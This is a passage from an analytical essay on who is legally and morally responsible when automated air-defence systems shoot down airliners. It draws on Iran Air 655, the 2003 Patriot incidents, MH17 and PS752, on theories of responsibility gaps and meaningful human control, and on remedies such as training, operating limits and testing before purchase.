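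Even then, knowing about a risk is different from knowing that a shootdown will happen. Suppose the system would attack one airliner in 10,000, and 3,000 fly past during the month the battery is in place. The chance of at least one shootdown is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or 26%. Taking that chance might well be reckless, but the commander could truthfully say that a shootdown was unlikely. A general who deployed ten such batteries would expose 30,000 flights, and the chance of at least one shootdown would be 95%. The general can therefore predict the deaths more confidently than anyone at the battery, while knowing nothing about the particular flight. War crimes law is poorly suited to this kind of decision because it deals mainly with people who attack particular targets.

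The people who bought or tested the system are even less likely to be convicted. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but sets no penalty for a poor review. Officials may have approved the weapon years before the war, and under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is generally liable only if they meant to make it easier. A person who hid a known fault might be guilty of fraud or manslaughter under national law, but an honest but inadequate test programme probably would not be a crime.

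A claim against the state is more likely to succeed. International law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the country's own, so claimants don't have to show which soldier was at fault. They still have to show that the state broke a rule. They could point to the missing precautions, or to Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks these rules if its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. If such a mistake doesn't break them, and the state took every feasible precaution, the state may owe nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) describes this as a gap built into the law of armed conflict, in which "no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harmful acts".

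Suing the manufacturer would also avoid the need to prove criminal intent, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out. In the United States, though, companies that supply the military have strong defences. According to *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, a claim may fail if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and certain other conditions hold. Some courts also protect suppliers whose products the military uses in combat. "You don't really have liability in war," the philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, although he noted that the military itself could sue a supplier for a bad product.

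### What happened after the shootdowns

#### Iran Air 655

The American inquiry found mistakes aboard the Vincennes, but none that warranted punishment. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes reviews of Fogarty's findings by his superiors. One of them, Admiral Crowe, wrote that the accident "was not the result of culpable conduct". He held Iran principally responsible because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner take off toward it.

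US Central Command had given one officer a letter of censure, a mild measure that would have stayed off the officer's record. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because such letters are supposed to be private and the case had become too well known to keep this one private. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as Lieutenant Commander Lustig, whom the inquiry had faulted for not adequately checking the information that went to the captain.

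Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his performance in command of the Vincennes (Los Angeles Times, *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*). The Navy's own historian is more critical, writing in *The Fog of War* that Rogers had entered Iranian waters against standing orders after the ship's helicopter reported coming under fire (Cox, 2018). The admiral who then let the Vincennes open fire on the Iranian boats did not know where the ship was. The Navy could have disciplined Rogers for entering those waters even if the misidentification was an honest mistake.

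Relatives of the victims sued the United States for negligence and several companies for defects in the Aegis system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law allows some negligence suits against the government, but not over combat in time of war, and the court held that this exception applied even though Congress had not declared war. The exception would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

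The judges saw three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want service members to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while defending their own lives.

The manufacturers could not claim the government's immunity, but the court held that they owed no duty of care to people the military directed force against. It therefore never examined whether the design of Aegis had contributed to the mistake. In 1993 a federal court in California used similar reasoning to dismiss a suit by the families of US Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War. The family of the F/A-18 pilot who died in 2003 would probably have faced the same obstacle if they had sued Patriot's makers.

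President Reagan announced that the United States would make *ex gratia* payments, which involve no admission of liability, to the families of Flight 655's victims, according to a legal opinion by the US Department of Justice. In 1996 the United States and Iran settled the case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The *Settlement Agreement* in the court's records sets aside $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. It notes that the United States had expressed "deep regret" and says that the agreement is not a legal precedent.

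#### MH17

In November 2022, a court convicted three men over the downing of flight MH17, although none of them had fired the missile. The District Court of The Hague (2022) sentenced Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment for causing the crash and murdering everyone aboard. Girkin was the separatists' highest military commander, Dubinskiy had organised the launcher's transport, and Kharchenko had arranged its escort and guarded the launch site. None of them came to the trial. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because there was no evidence that he had contributed to the launch. It also awarded the relatives more than 16 million euros.

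It appeared to the judges that the missile crew had mistaken the airliner MH17 for a military aircraft. The mistake didn't help the defendants, because they were on trial for murder under Dutch law and the crew had deliberately fired at an aircraft with people in it. Soldiers of a state at war could have claimed combatant immunity. But Russia denied controlling the separatists, and the defendants denied belonging to its armed forces. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the defendants therefore had no right to take part in the fighting. The verdict would be a poor precedent for prosecuting a regular soldier who made the same mistake.

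Nobody has tried the launcher's crew, whose identities are unknown. The court assumed that they were Russian soldiers, Just Security reported. In February 2023, the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2023) said investigators could not establish why the crew had fired, what their assignment was or what information they had. A court would need those facts to judge the operator. The prosecutors had learned a lot about how Russia decided to supply the launcher, but not enough to convict anyone else. The Dutch police suspended the investigation after exhausting all leads.

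The international cases against Russia did not depend on those facts. In May 2025, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, decided that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September, according to JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*.

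In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. According to FlightGlobal, all 17 judges agreed, and they too thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court saw no need to decide who had fired. In a statement quoted by Dhaka Stream, it accepted that a Buk launcher operating alone could not tell civilian from military aircraft, and found that Russia had taken no measures to identify its targets accurately. The Ukrainian legal group ULAG cites a passage saying the planning of the attack should have included steps to verify what the aircraft was. So the failure began in the planning, before anyone looked at the screen, as it may have in the invented case. The Kremlin said it would disregard the judgment.

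#### PS752

Iran punished the people who operated the weapon. In April 2023, a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years, ten of them enforceable, and the other nine defendants received one to three years.

The commander received ten years for using the weapon without permission and three for being an accessory to manslaughter, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The Iranian judiciary attributed the shootdown to the commander's "ignorance of the situation" and mistaken belief that the target was hostile, as quoted in *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison*. That belief would be a defence to a charge of deliberately attacking civilians but not to one of firing without permission, which may help explain why most of the sentence was for disobedience.

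Human Rights Watch said Iran's trial of 10 troops for downing a Ukrainian airliner lacked any transparency, so outsiders can't check the evidence. The victims' families called the ruling a sham and complained that the court convicted low-ranking officers and spared their commanders. Iran offered each bereaved family $150,000, according to DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023).

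#### Who escaped punishment

Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Across all these incidents, who was punished had little to do with who had made the mistake likely.

| Shootdown | Punishment | Others whose decisions contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None, after Carlucci withdrew the letter of censure | Designers of the IFF equipment and the large screens |
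| Patriot, 2003 | None | Those who chose the wide missile criteria, trained the crews and deployed a battery before its communications equipment arrived |
| MH17 | Life sentences for three absent separatists | The launcher's crew, and whoever sent it out without the rest of its battery |
| PS752 | Prison sentences for the Tor-M1's commander and nine others | Officials who kept the airspace open |

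The people in the right-hand column did not necessarily commit a crime, and for most of them there is no evidence that they did. But no individual faced legal consequences for the organisational failings behind the Patriot shootdowns. Only the Iranians were punished for operating a weapon, after a trial that outsiders could not assess.

### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers think existing law can deal with automated weapons if militaries decide in advance who is responsible for what. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that somebody is responsible even when no human controls a particular engagement, because people program the weapon and decide to use it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the focus on whether a human is in or on the loop ignores "upstream human involvement". DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to require meaningful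 human control at several stages of a weapon's development and use.

In the invented case, one officer might certify the battery's criteria for a missile, another might authorise each operating mode for that airspace, and a third might confirm that the crew had the airline schedules. This would make discipline easier, because investigators could check whether each officer had done their job. It could also help to prove recklessness, since an officer who had signed a list of known faults could hardly claim not to know about them. But a state would have to enforce these duties against its own officers, and the United States withdrew even a mild letter of censure after Flight 655. And no one would be liable if all three had done their jobs properly and the battery still shot down the airliner.

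In a 2016 article, Rebecca Crootof imagines an autonomous weapon shooting down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof does not want to punish anyone in such a case, and instead proposes "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under the 2016 proposal, the state would pay when an autonomous weapon seriously violated the laws of war, even if nobody was at fault. The 2022 version would also cover lawful attacks that harm civilians, whatever the weapon.

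In the hypothetical case, the families would not have to prove what the operator knew or obtain the secret software. The state would also have a financial reason to narrow the criteria for classifying an object as a missile and to give its crews airline schedules. It is uncertain how strong that reason would be. At the average paid for Flight 655's Iranian victims, compensation for 150 deaths would cost about $37 million, while a new Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion.

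The reasons the American judges gave in 1992 also count against war torts, but less strongly. Because the state would pay instead of the operator, crews would have less reason to hesitate in battle, although a government worried about the cost might order them to hold fire more often. The 2016 proposal is open to the objection that compensating only the victims of mistakes is arbitrary. The 2022 proposal avoids this objection by covering other civilian victims too, but that would cost far more and make states less likely to agree.

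States are not close to agreeing on even much smaller steps. In November 2026, members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to approve a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

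## Is it fair to blame an operator who could not have known better?

A state can owe compensation for shooting down an airliner even if nobody in its forces deserves blame. Philosophers commonly hold that a person can be blamed only if they had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article on machines that learn, Matthias sets stricter conditions, under which a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among suitable alternatives.

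In the hypothetical air defence case, the operator had ten seconds, saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply, and approved an attack that killed 150 people on an airliner. Lack of time, poor situational awareness and poor understanding of the system each weaken the case for blame in different ways.

### What the operator could do and know

Lack of time mainly reduces control. In semi-automatic mode, the operator had some control because they could have held fire, but ten seconds gave them little chance to use it well. In automatic mode, they might have had none. If noticing the track, understanding it and pressing the button take 12 seconds and the weapon fires after 10, no operator can stop it.

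Whether poor situational awareness excuses an operator depends on why they didn't know more. Nobody had told the Patriot crew that a friendly Tornado was returning to base. The air defence adviser on USS Vincennes had a console that showed the airliner climbing but didn't check it. The adviser is more open to blame because checking was possible and was part of the job, although the battle around the ship is a partial excuse.

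An operator who doesn't understand the system can't tell how risky it is to trust the display. Whether they should have known depends on what they could have found out. The Army had not warned Patriot crews about the software's known faults, so it would be unreasonable to blame a newly trained lieutenant for trusting the symbol on the display. A specialist who had seen the test results would have a much weaker excuse.

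Giving operators more information does not always make it fair to blame them. An article in the German journal Ethik und Militär describes a test display for a planned European combat air system. The display labels a vehicle as a Russian air defence system with 83% probability, marks its "cannon" and "radar", and offers buttons for further checks. An operator must either trust the software or check every object and lose most of the speed that automation was meant to provide. The article concludes that it seems inappropriate to hold operators "fully responsible" for the resulting errors. That wording allows for partial responsibility, for instance if an operator had plenty of time and skipped an easy check.

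It is also fair to blame an operator who ignored a clear warning. Suppose a colleague says that the track is a scheduled flight, and the operator fires without asking more. The operator had a reason to doubt the display and could have taken the safer option of waiting. It matters how clear the warning was. The single call of "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes gave the captain a reason to ask a question but did not establish that the plane was an airliner.

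An operator can also be to blame for something they did earlier. Suppose they know that the software confuses airliners with missiles, tell nobody and start their shift anyway. If the system then targets an airliner, ten seconds may be too short to prevent the shootdown, but the operator had days to report the fault. Soldiers often can't refuse a post, so it is usually fair to expect only that they report the problem or ask for a safer setting. An operator who reported it and was ordered back to the console has a much better excuse.

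Even a blameless operator may owe the victims' families an explanation. Matthias distinguishes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs from deserving resentment or censure. An honest account of what the screen showed could also help investigators find out who else contributed to the mistake.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with some machines, if the operator is not to blame, there may be nobody who is.

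The argument starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and a person who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division works because users can predict what the product will do.

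A machine that keeps learning while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but neither it nor the building's users can predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. Matthias argues that blaming anyone would be unjust because nobody had enough control. Society is also unwilling to give up such machines, so it faces a *responsibility gap*.

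Patriot's software in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, so this part of the argument does not apply to it. A drone's image recogniser is closer, because nobody wrote its criteria. But if developers stop training it before delivery, it does not keep changing in use as the lift does. Matthias also considers human supervision impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to control in real time. That describes an air defence system in automatic mode quite well.

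However, people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular accident. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes airliners for missiles can be to blame for placing it beside a busy airport, even though nobody could say which flight it would hit. Matthias is therefore too quick to dismiss statistics about a machine's performance on the grounds that they are no guarantee against errors.

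The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed a related argument about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument has five steps:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, above all for civilians.
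2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon chose its own target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer in the relevant way.
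5. Since nobody can be held responsible, using such a weapon in war is wrong.

The requirement in the first step comes from respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The objection is to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so a single accident with no culprit does not make a weapon unacceptable.

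Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for those choices. The comparison is a reply to the objection that anything able to choose for itself must also be responsible for its choices.

Unlike Patriot, Sparrow's imagined aircraft has something like reasons of its own. He accepts that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, and that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for some time. But he describes a fighter pilot whose software marks objects as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible for a decision based on a wrong marking. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in nearly that pilot's position.

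### Can commanders take responsibility for the risk?

A commander who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. According to Sparrow, militaries prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. He thinks this is fair if "autonomous" only means somewhat unpredictable, but not if the weapon really chooses its own targets.

In a 2026 article, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that today's weapons execute processes rather than make choices, and that the people who set their limits remain in control. An anti-tank weapon might be able to distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. If the commander sends it to farmland during the harvest and it destroys a combine, the commander is clearly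 to blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, another reply to Sparrow, also argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

This is a good answer for a commander who knows which things the weapon confuses, but it does not cover a commander whom nobody told. If test engineers knew about a fault and did not report it, much of the blame moves to them. If a recogniser fails in conditions that nobody thought to test, the commander may only have accepted the general risk that new software has unknown faults. Accepting that risk can be reckless, but it is a vaguer charge than ignoring a known fault.

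### Can an organisation share the responsibility?

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, uses the example of an ordinary air strike to show why this is plausible. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended choice of bombs. Legal and military experts have already vetted the target. The night is cloudy, so the pilot never sees the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and satellite signals guide them down.

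The pilot authorises the release but relies on other people for nearly everything that makes the attack right or wrong. Umbrello concludes that it is a mistake to look for control in the individual operator, and better to ask how the military as a whole controls its attacks. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, at how militaries buy software. Drawing on four cases, including the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, it argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors "set end-users up to fail", though it accepts that human error also contributed.

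Spreading responsibility can make each person's share look small. Suppose five people must each check a weapon's software, and each check independently has a 50% chance of catching a certain fault.

| Who skips the check | Chance that the fault gets through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% |
| One person | 6% |
| All five | 100% |

A person who skips a check believing that the other four will do theirs raises the risk of missing the fault by about three percentage points. If all five reason this way, the fault is certain to get through. Each is a little careless, but none seems to deserve blame in proportion to 150 deaths. A person who knows that the other four have skipped their checks, and skips the last one, raises the risk from 50% to 100% and is much more to blame for the same omission. Fair blame therefore depends partly on what people knew about one another's work, which an organisation chart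 does not show.

The organisation itself can apologise, pay compensation and retrain its crews. It is unclear whether that satisfies Sparrow's requirement. He wants relatives to learn who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, and naming the Army may not be enough.

### Is a gap acceptable if fewer people die?

Suppose that during a war, a hand-controlled weapon would shoot down four airliners, each through someone's carelessness, while an automatic one would shoot down one through nobody's fault. Sparrow's requirement might favour the hand-controlled weapon, even though it would kill more people, because there would be someone to hold responsible. Most airline passengers would presumably prefer the automatic weapon.

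People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. A wrecked vehicle is a much smaller loss than a planeload of people, but societies also treat some deaths as accidents.

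Sparrow answers that respect for people's lives matters in its own right, apart from the number of deaths. This will not persuade someone who thinks that saving three planeloads of people shows more respect than identifying a culprit. Sparrow also argues, more practically, that if nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, prosecution becomes pointless and armies will fight worse wars. In that case, the automatic weapon's advantage might not last, because its users would have less reason to place it carefully.

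The claim that fewer people would die also needs evidence. The known shootdowns can't provide it because they don't include the engagements that went right. Even if the claim is true, someone still has to tell the families of those who do die why nobody is answerable.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The opposite worry is that people will blame someone who doesn't deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the machine's reputation.

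One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. But early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission found wider problems too, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

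Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall alarm then stopped because the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the alarm started again.

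The pilots made a serious mistake, but the rules for approving autopilots also helped make the pilots the obvious culprits. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Elish therefore thinks a moral crumple zone is more than an ordinary scapegoat, because it can result from how engineers and regulators divide the work between operator and machine, even if no one sets out to blame the operator.

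People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians repeated the treatment because their screens showed that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when the public hears about the operator before it hears about the software.

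A person in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled automatic braking. But the driver had been looking down, possibly at a video. Blaming the driver for looking down can be fair even if the driver doesn't deserve blame for the whole accident.

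Elish worked from accident reports and press coverage, so these cases do not show how the public typically divides blame between operators, commanders and machines. An experiment could measure this by describing the same shootdown to different groups and varying only how much time the operator had. If people blamed an operator with ten seconds as much as one with two minutes, that would be good evidence that they overlook limits on the operator's control.

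According to Bode and Watts, operators, the lowest-ranking people involved, often have to answer for flaws in a weapon's design and use. But of the five shootdowns they studied, only the one over Tehran in 2020 is known to have led to lasting punishment for people who operated the weapon. Their claim describes public explanations, such as the "Blaming Men, Not Machines" headline about the Vincennes, better than it describes the punishments.

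### A gap and a scapegoat in the same case

The same case can involve both a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, and a moral crumple zone, where the operator gets it anyway. Suppose that in the hypothetical airliner shootdown, the engineers tested the software properly, the commander had no reason to suspect a fault, and the operator did as well as anyone could in ten seconds. Nobody deserves blame, but 150 people are dead and their families want to know who did it. That makes a scapegoat useful, and the operator is the easiest person to name because they approved the shot.

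Suppose the commander knew about the fault and kept quiet. There is no gap in responsibility, because the commander deserves the blame, but people may still blame the operator. An inquiry that examines only the operator can't distinguish this case from one in which nobody deserves blame, and it may let the commander escape blame.

Bode and Watts make a similar point about Flight 752, writing that a focus on human "error" distracts from how the technology "structures the use of force". The operator apparently did mistake an airliner for a cruise missile, so the phrase "human error" can be true. But it can also mislead, because it describes only the last step and doesn't explain why the operator had so little information or whether the mistake was blameworthy. As Elish notes, the phrase usually refers to the operator's error and not the designer's, although designers' errors are also human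 errors.

In 1974, the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer proposed a more informative vocabulary for accident investigators. He wanted them to separate errors induced by the aircraft's design from those caused by ignorance, the environment, psychological or social pressures, or deliberately ignoring good practice. The last of these most clearly deserves blame. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss took roughly this approach. It listed eight contributory factors, and carelessness by the crew was not one of them.

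Blaming structural causes can also obscure the responsibility of people other than the operator. Someone chose Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles, and someone sent a battery to war before its communications equipment had arrived. If an inquiry attributes a shootdown only to "the system", nobody has to explain those decisions.

### Control as a link to human reasons

One way to prevent responsibility gaps is to design weapons so that somebody is always properly in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for this. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one designer or operator who properly understands what it does and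 the moral significance of what it does.

Suppose the invented battery is in automatic mode and its software classifies the airliner as a cruise missile. The relevant reason is that nobody should attack an airliner. The software responds only to data such as speed, course and the missing IFF reply, so it would fire at either an airliner or a missile that produced the same readings. An operator with a flight schedule and enough time could make the system as a whole respond to the difference. An operator with ten seconds and no schedule can't, so tracking fails.

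Tracing can fail even if people in the organisation have all the necessary knowledge between them. An engineer may know that the software confuses climbing airliners with missiles, but not that the army has placed the battery near an airport. The commander knows about the airport but not about the fault. If nobody puts the two facts together and the battery shoots down an airliner, the shootdown does not trace back to anyone who understood what the weapon was likely to do there.

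Switching to semi-automatic mode would not fix either problem, because the operator would approve the shot with the same information. By contrast, a ship's gun that fires by itself might satisfy both conditions if the ship were far from any air route, the gun fired only at objects flying just above the water and faster than any airliner, and the captain understood these limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more pessimistic. They conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning international law requires or adjust well enough to morally relevant features of their surroundings.

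Wood thinks that requiring a weapon to respond to reasons asks too much. He gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C). It can't respond to a visiting colleague's medical need for a warmer room, but the person who set it is still in control, and is at fault for forgetting the colleague. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with criminal negligence. Wood argues that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, so what matters is whether people set sensible limits before using it.

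The thermostat example helps in assigning blame because it shows that control and good use are different. But a thermostat's owner knows what it does and can easily foresee a cold room, whereas a commander may not be able to foresee what a complicated classifier will do near an airport. Wood also assumes competent users acting in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in use.

Bode and Watts consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of attack decisive, so on their view the two conditions could be too weak. A shootdown might be traced to a well-informed planner who set the weapon's limits months earlier, while the operator had no better chance of stopping it than before. That may make somebody answerable, but it does not give the operator a way to prevent the mistake. A military that relies on limits set in advance can fairly hold the planner responsible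 for them, but it can't also fairly blame the operator for failing to catch, within ten seconds, a mistake those limits allowed.

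## What would give the operator real control, and do the rules require it?

Five remedies could help prevent a wrong shot: clearer displays, longer training, independent information about targets, limits on where and when a weapon may attack, and tougher tests before a military buys it. The first three help the operator, but limits and tests can work even when the operator has no time to act. The choice therefore depends partly on how much control an operator can have at the moment of firing.

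### Displays and training after the Vincennes

In 1990 the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, largely in response to the shootdown of Iran Air 655. Its psychologists studied how a ship's command team judges an unidentified aircraft and developed training methods and an experimental display.

On the Vincennes, altitude appeared only as a number on individual consoles, so a sailor had to remember earlier readings to know whether a plane was climbing. The experimental display plotted a track's height against its distance from the ship, so a climb appeared as a rising line. It also showed the assumptions behind an explanation of the track and the evidence for and against it, so a team convinced that it faced an F-14 would have had the contrary evidence on the same screen.

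Each feature addresses a mistake that Fogarty documented, but only if somebody looks, and the Vincennes's air defence adviser did not. The programme therefore also trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and to review their own mistakes after each exercise. Its researchers worked mainly in simulators, where they could run different teams through the same scenario. Nobody can know how many real shootdowns their methods prevented, because such incidents were already rare. The lesson did not last everywhere. In its inquiry into the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024, 36 years after the Vincennes, the Navy found that sailors had not challenged their superiors forcefully enough.

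Scenario-based training is especially useful for rare errors. If a weapon's software mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, a crew that handles 100 flights a day will meet the error about once in 200 days. A simulator can produce it every hour, but crews may then come to expect it too often. Soldiers who see an airliner that looks like a missile in half of their exercises may hesitate over a real missile, so instructors need to include simulated missile attacks and score both wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire. The good results of Hawley's trial course for Patriot crews support this kind of training.

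Adding warnings to an existing machine is cheaper than training people, but probably less effective. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University describes how Tesla tried this with Autopilot. After American regulators linked misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Tesla provided no training with the update, and drivers' videos suggested that its instructions were easy to ignore. Four months later, the regulators opened an investigation into the update.

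### How the Army and the Navy run similar weapons

The same study compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both can detect, identify and engage targets automatically, and a person can halt an automatic engagement in either. The two services have given people different instructions for using these functions.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode covers the whole task | Crews can separately activate rules for IFF queries, for identifying tracks and for removing clutter |
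| Official preference | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine and training favoured decisions by sailors |
| Training | "Rote drills", according to critics | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty |
| Who identifies a track | A small crew at two consoles | Several qualified officers and sailors |

The separate Aegis rules give a crew more choice about what to automate. Sailors can let the computer remove weather clutter from their screens and still identify every aircraft themselves. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic feature offered few such choices.

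Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy towards human judgement. They also point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. They quote a researcher who said that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect a fully automatic one. So choosing the more cautious mode achieves little unless the crew has been trained to make the extra decision well.

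The comparison is weaker as evidence that the Navy's way is safer. The manual it relies on dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Its advice was not especially cautious either. Sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not answer the IFF query and time was short, which is close to the inference that led to the Tornado shootdown. The study also says Aegis identified Flight 655 as civilian, although according to Fogarty, the system could not identify types of aircraft. A month after the study appeared, the Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an American jet.

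Nobody can say which service had the lower error rate, because there were so few accidents on each side and there is no count of the engagements that went right. But the comparison shows that an organisation influences which errors its crews are likely to make. Patriot crews accepted a wrong label, and the Vincennes crew overlooked a correct altitude reading.

The evidence from airliners is similar and covers far more flying hours. Airbus builds in hard limits that pilots can't exceed, whereas Boeing lets pilots override the automation, and both have good safety records. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if designers apply it consistently and tell users about every change.

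### Outside information and limits set in advance

In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, independent information more than doubled the share of attacks that were correct, while a second look at the same data added little. But outside sources can fail. An enemy can jam a radio link to air traffic control, and a list of friendly flights becomes misleading when a plane is late. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what a crew may do without the information. If the crew may fire as usual, airliners lose the link's protection whenever it is jammed, but if the crew must hold fire, an enemy can disable the battery by jamming its radio.

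Limits on area, duration and target type work differently, because they reduce how many harmless objects the weapon has a chance to misjudge:

*chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of harmless objects examined)*

Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a military one, and that its errors are independent. If it searches a whole town and examines 100 civilian lorries, the chance of at least one false match is 39%. If its commander confines it to a short stretch of road for a few minutes and it examines only five, the chance falls to 2.5%, without any improvement in the software or any action by the operator.

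Limits also have drawbacks. Narrower criteria for classifying something as a missile would have spared the Tornado, but an army that narrows them too far will fail to recognize a real missile of an unfamiliar type. An enemy who learns the limits can stay just outside them, and limits protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw.

### What a test before purchase can prove

A military could refuse to buy a weapon until ordinary crews have shown they can supervise it. Before 2003, no test had shown that ordinary Patriot crews could do so.

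Boeing's 737 Max shows why testing the machine alone is not enough. When Boeing assessed the danger of a malfunction in MCAS, new software meant to keep the aircraft stable, it assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way. American investigators cited by Kahn and colleagues studied two crashes, which killed 346 people, and one near-crash. They found that the pilots' responses varied and did not match Boeing's assumption.

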